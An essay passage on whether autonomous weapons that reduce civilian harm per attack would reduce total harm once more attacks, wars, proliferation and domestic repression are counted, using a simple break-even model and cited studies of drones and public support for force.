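Few armies could collect so many comparable engagements in a real war, and it would be wrong to let an unproven machine shoot at people to find out how often it errs. They could instead show recorded scenes to soldiers and machines and compare their decisions on whether to fire. Because both would judge the same scenes, the test could need as few as 1,600 of them if the machine never went wrong where the soldier was right. Investigators would have to know who the people in the recordings really were. The recordings would also show how the enemy behaved in the past, so a machine trained on similar material would do better in the test than against an enemy that had since changed. The soldiers would have an advantage too, because they would be sitting safely in front of a screen, without the fear that makes a patrol shoot too soon.

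## Whether less harm in each attack means less harm in the war

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only how often the machine goes wrong when it attacks. The number of civilians who die in a war also depends on how many attacks the army makes. If N is the number of attacks and h is the average number of civilians that each one kills, then

total deaths = N × h

Suppose an army fights a campaign with soldiers, who make 100 attacks and kill an average of one civilian in each, or 100 in total. Autonomous weapons would kill an average of one civilian in every two attacks, but because they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the army uses them for 300 attacks, and 150 civilians die. A reviewer who examined the attacks one by one would still find that the weapons killed half as many civilians per attack as the soldiers did.

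If N₁ and h₁ are the soldiers' figures and N₂ and h₂ the machines', the machines reduce total deaths only if

N₂/N₁ < h₁/h₂

A weapon that halves the harm in each attack therefore saves lives so long as the army makes fewer than twice as many attacks. The limit is ten times as many attacks if the weapon cuts the harm by 90%, but only 1.25 times as many if it cuts the harm by 20%. Werner (2025), in *High-tech Wars, the Future of Peace Ethics*, warns that promises of precision are overstated, and such an error can turn an expected fall in civilian deaths into a rise. If an army makes 50% more attacks with a weapon that halves the harm, it kills 25% fewer civilians, but if the weapon cuts the harm by only 20%, the army kills 20% more.

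The formula leaves out the civilians whom an attack saves, for example by destroying a rocket launcher, so a larger N isn't always worse. But armies usually attack their most important targets first, so the extra 200 attacks will probably achieve less than the first 100 did.

### Whether wars become easier to start

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that many political scientists treat war as a failure of bargaining. Each government compares what it could get by negotiating with what it expects to gain by fighting, minus its losses from the war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer war losses worth 20 whether or not it won. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both will prefer any division that gives each side more than 30.

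If machines cut the first country's losses from fighting to 5, it will insist on at least 45. The second country would still concede up to 70, so they can agree, but a smaller misjudgement could now prevent a deal. Suppose the first country's generals wrongly believe that they have an 80% chance of winning. If they expect losses of 20, they will demand at least 60, which the second country can accept, but if they expect losses of 5, they will demand at least 75, which is more than it would concede.

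Walsh and Schulzke also discuss moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Sam Peltzman similarly found that drivers who feel safer may drive more dangerously. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argue that drones create moral hazard for governments, which can fight without losing soldiers while foreign civilians bear the danger.

The evidence that drones increase support for using force is mixed. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. A guest post in The American Prospect reports a similar effect among the public, though from a survey without a random sample. But people who read that a government has chosen drones may infer other things about the war, such as that it would be especially dangerous for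 ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three survey experiments that led respondents to believe the weather had determined the choice. In these experiments, support for military action did not differ between drones and ground troops. Walsh had helped to design the earlier experiments, so the new results cast doubt on his own findings.

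This weakens the claim that voters will back more wars if their own soldiers are safe. It is less informative about leaders, who can often order a small strike without asking voters. In a later book based on case studies, archives and experiments, Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force (MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). The evidence is therefore fairly good for raids, patrols and single strikes, but much weaker for full-scale wars.

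Precise weapons may also make the public less tolerant of civilian deaths, because people expect such weapons to spare civilians, as Walsh argues in an abstract reposted on the research blog beSpacific. In one of his experiments, the prospect of civilian deaths reduced support for using force more than the prospect of military deaths or of failure. If governments respond to public opinion, they will make fewer attacks or take more care over each, and either would reduce the total harm to civilians.

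Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, draws on work by Maciej Zając to reply that fear of casualties rarely prevents war. The United States could bomb Barbados into surrender with almost no losses, but the political, economic and moral consequences deter it. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite very heavy losses.

That leaves out the governments in between, and Wood himself describes one. Nineteen American servicemen died in Somalia in 1993, and he blames the reaction to those deaths for the failure to intervene in Rwanda the following year, when at least 500,000 people were murdered in about 100 days. He concludes that autonomous weapons would mainly make humanitarian wars more likely, because such wars bring the intervening country no gain and are the hardest to justify to the families of dead soldiers. This is plausible, but fear of casualties can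 also keep a democracy out of wars it ought not to fight, and leaders can call those wars humanitarian too. Autonomous weapons might not have helped much in Rwanda anyway, because they would have had to tell men with machetes from the neighbours they were hunting.

### Faster targeting, wider spread and use at home

Once a war has begun, an army can attack only as many targets as its staff can find and its aircraft can reach. Decision-support systems help staff find more targets, and autonomous weapons let an army reach more of them because each drone no longer needs its own operator. Price also affects how many aircraft an army can field. Lin-Greenberg notes that a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million, while a Predator drone with similar capabilities costs just over $4 million.

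Lavender reportedly proposed up to 37,000 people as targets, but we can't tell from that figure how long the list would have been without the software, or how many extra attacks followed. It's reasonable to believe that these tools increase the number of attacks, but nobody can yet reliably estimate by how much.

The weapons may also spread to armies and armed groups that take less care. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, argue that four properties could encourage this, because the weapons are cheap, militarily effective, precise and expendable. They support autonomous weapons that obey an ethical code, and they suggest that the spread of such weapons might not be undesirable, because an ethical weapon would almost by definition not extend a war beyond its original scope. That argument holds only while the weapon keeps its code, which a buyer may not want.

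Remotely piloted drones have spread, and MIT News reports that about 100 countries now have access to military ones. There is less evidence that autonomous weapons have spread. Sparrow told Jacobin that the Zaporizhzhia drone, which used a widely available chip, showed that others could develop the same capacity, but he was not sure the drone was fully autonomous. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue more generally that AI lets one determined person do what once took a team of experts.

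Suppose a careful army cuts the number of civilians it kills from 100 to 50 by adopting the weapon, and three armed groups copy it and each kill 20 civilians they couldn't otherwise have reached. The army kills far fewer civilians, but the total number of deaths rises by ten. How far the army is responsible for this depends on whether the groups would have built the weapon without its example. If they can buy the parts in a shop, they probably would have, and the army would achieve little by forgoing the weapon.

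Finally, the weapons could add to the total if a government used them against its own people, who may have been safer while the ruler needed soldiers who could refuse to shoot. Grey and Segerie warn that AI surveillance could help governments control hundreds of millions of people, but this is not evidence that rulers have used autonomous weapons in this way. The argument rests mostly on what soldiers have done in past uprisings. Counting deaths can also mislead badly here, because if everyone knows that the machines will fire on a crowd, no crowd may gather, and a ruler could hold on to power for decades with N at zero.

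### Deterrence and shorter wars

A low N can also be a good thing. Umbrello and his co-authors suggest that autonomous weapons might prevent wars by making retaliation certain. They cite Seth Baum's idea of "winter-safe deterrence", in which states threaten each other with weapons that could not cause a nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that might follow a nuclear war. If such weapons allowed states to give up nuclear ones, even a small reduction in the chance of nuclear war could save more lives than would be lost through all the errors at checkpoints.

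Their own example of a deterrent threat, though, is to send a swarm that will poison the enemy's streams and burn its farms, as well as destroy its armies. A weapon that obeyed the laws of war would not do much of this, so an enemy that knew about its code would have little reason to believe the threat. States could still threaten to destroy each other's armies, but that threat may not be frightening enough to replace a nuclear deterrent.

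Sending weapons that put no crew at risk may also be a weaker way to show determination. In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), Lin-Greenberg describes asking participants to choose between a crewed B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed one. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed they had "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, because the crewed aircraft signalled resolve and the uncrewed one signalled capability.

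*On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) is more dismissive. It describes a 2024 conference panel in Washington that seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones. Schwarz objects that deterrence theory assumes purely rational actors and predictable consequences. Those assumptions often fail, but a government does not have to be perfectly rational to hesitate before attacking a well-armed neighbour. The deterrence claim is hard to test because wars that deterrence prevents cannot be observed.

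Supporters can also argue that better weapons end wars sooner. An army that makes 30 attacks a month for five months makes the same number of attacks as one that makes ten a month for 15 months, but civilians have ten fewer months of hunger and displacement. However, casualties are one of the pressures that end wars. Walsh and Schulzke note that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. A state that fights with machines instead of soldiers might win faster, but if it doesn't win, its lower casualties put less pressure on it to stop.

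The American drone campaigns are the nearest thing to a test. President Obama said in 2013 that they had removed dozens of skilled al-Qaeda commanders. David Kilcullen, who helped to shape American counterinsurgency policy, and Andrew Exum, an army veteran, argued that the strikes angered local people and let technology replace strategy. Walsh and Schulzke leave open who is right. When they wrote, the campaigns had lasted about 15 years, which gives little support to the idea that precise weapons lead to short wars.

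Walsh and Schulzke also report that critics blame drones for as many as 800 civilian casualties in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, though some estimates are much higher. By the American military's count, around 66,000 civilians died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. If the alternative to the drones was another invasion, they saved a great many people. If the alternative was to do nothing, or to rely on police and diplomacy, they may have cost hundreds of lives. (The Iraq figure also includes people killed by insurgents, so it isn't a fair measure of what American soldiers did.)

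### Limited force in place of full war

Lin-Greenberg gives the best experimental evidence for the opposite case. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

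All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Those four suggested measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, the chance that all three would end up in the crewed group is 1 in 35. The result is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg says there were too few games for statistical inference. He supports it with a survey experiment on military officers.

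Real events fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

So drones may produce more incidents, each less likely to grow into a war, and the same kind of break-even condition applies. Suppose that over a decade crewed aircraft would cause ten incidents, each with a 5% chance of starting a war, and drones would cause 30. The expected number of wars is 0.5 with crewed aircraft. With drones, it is 0.3 if each incident has a 1% chance of starting a war, but 0.6 if the chance is 2%. Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war, and MIT News quotes him as warning of the moral hazard when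 leaders think they have little to lose by using force.

Lin-Greenberg's games also leave out the case that matters most for autonomous weapons, in which a machine's attack kills people. The teams were deciding how to respond to the loss of an unarmed machine. A country whose soldiers or civilians have just died in a machine's attack may be as angry as if a pilot had killed them. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

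Wood uses a similar argument to defend giving autonomous weapons to countries under attack. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO states sent arms but no troops because they feared a war with Russia. Wood thinks that advanced autonomous weapons would let them help nearly as much as sending troops would, with much less danger of escalation, and that Ukraine would need fewer people to operate them. This is a good argument when the victim is as easy to identify as Ukraine was. But an aggressor can also give autonomous weapons to separatists in a neighbouring country and deny that it is at war.

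### Schwarz's objection to asking only about the law

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in September 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that researchers and officials often start from the wrong question when they ask what a weapon needs to comply with the law. She would ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to "a more violent future". An army can act lawfully and still act wrongly, and she thinks labels such as "responsible AI" make this easier to forget.

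In her 2025 essay, Schwarz argues that AI is valuable to armies because it lets them act quickly and on a large scale. Moral reflection takes time, so an army that wants speed will tend to replace it with something a computer can process, such as a permitted number of civilian deaths. Each attack can then pass every check while the army kills faster than before. Schwarz says that just war theory and the laws of war were meant as restraints, partly so that the two sides could live in peace afterwards, and not as a checklist of this kind.

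She also worries about the companies that make the weapons. In its introduction to a podcast interview with her, the Carnegie Council describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its products. If that is right, the industry has a commercial interest in a large N, regardless of h.

Wood's reply to an earlier version of the worry about easier wars also applies to part of this one. If we should reject autonomous weapons because they make war easier to bear, we should also reject artillery and aircraft, and even body armour and field hospitals, which save soldiers' lives. We would have to reject guided bombs too, since a government may be more willing to bomb a city if it expects to avoid hitting a school. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the argument against autonomous weapons seems to prove too much.

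The reply succeeds against the principle that we should reject whatever makes war easier, but it is less successful against the principle that we should count the extra wars and attacks before deciding. Field hospitals probably pass that test easily, because they save many lives, including those of civilians, and few governments start a war because they have good field hospitals. A weapon that removes soldiers from the fighting altogether might have a much larger effect on the decision to fight. This is a difference of degree, but it matters because the break-even condition depends on the size of the effect.

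Schwarz would probably not welcome this defence, because she objects to treating the ethics of war as arithmetic and wants people who decide to kill to feel the weight of that decision. She is right that a death toll leaves out a great deal, including what a war does to those who fight it. But "more violent" is a comparison, and it's hard to see how anyone could make it without counting attacks and deaths at some point. Without a way to compare levels of violence, a government would get little help from her question in distinguishing a guided bomb from a field hospital.

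### One attack, one war or a whole policy

To Vima's *Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»;* (2026) introduces an interview with the philosopher Vincent Müller by presenting a dilemma: "good" wars are easier, while "bad" wars are less likely. Which side matters more depends on how much the comparison covers. Suppose a weapon halves the harm in each attack, but armies that have it make 50% more attacks in each war, and the number of wars in a decade rises from 10 to 12. If the wars are otherwise alike, harm falls by 25% per war and by 10% over the decade.

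| Civilian deaths | Without the weapon | With the weapon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attack | 1 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Per war | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Per decade | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |

The weapon does better at every level here, but its advantage shrinks from a half to a tenth. With 14 wars instead of 12, deaths over the decade would rise to 1,050, although the first two rows would not change.

The right comparison depends on what the decision-maker can change. An officer defending a checkpoint can change only how she carries out an attack, so she should compare attacks. A general planning a campaign decides how many attacks there will be, so he should compare whole campaigns that would achieve the same military result, including how long each would last.

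A government deciding whether to build, sell or ban the weapons has to compare the overall effects of each policy. These include wars the government might not otherwise fight, buyers who remove the safeguards, and rulers who use the weapons against crowds. The comparison should also include massacres that someone might become willing to stop if they had the weapons. Some extra wars would be worse than others, so the government would have to consider which wars it expects as well as how many.

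Whether giving up autonomous weapons would reduce harm in war depends partly on whether other countries give them up too. If one country gives them up and its rivals don't, it loses the gain in precision and does little to stop the weapons spreading. A treaty that most countries kept would prevent much more of the spread. It could therefore make sense for a country to keep the weapons while its rivals have them, but to support a ban if those rivals would agree to it.

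The evidence is weaker for wider comparisons, because an army could measure h in a careful trial, but nobody can run a trial on the number of wars in the next decade. That is a reason for governments to be less confident about the policy, but not a reason to assume that N will stay the same. They can try to limit N directly, for instance by requiring a vote in parliament before machines attack another country, as some already do before sending troops. This would restore part of the political difficulty of going to war that the machines remove, while keeping the reduction in harm from each attack.
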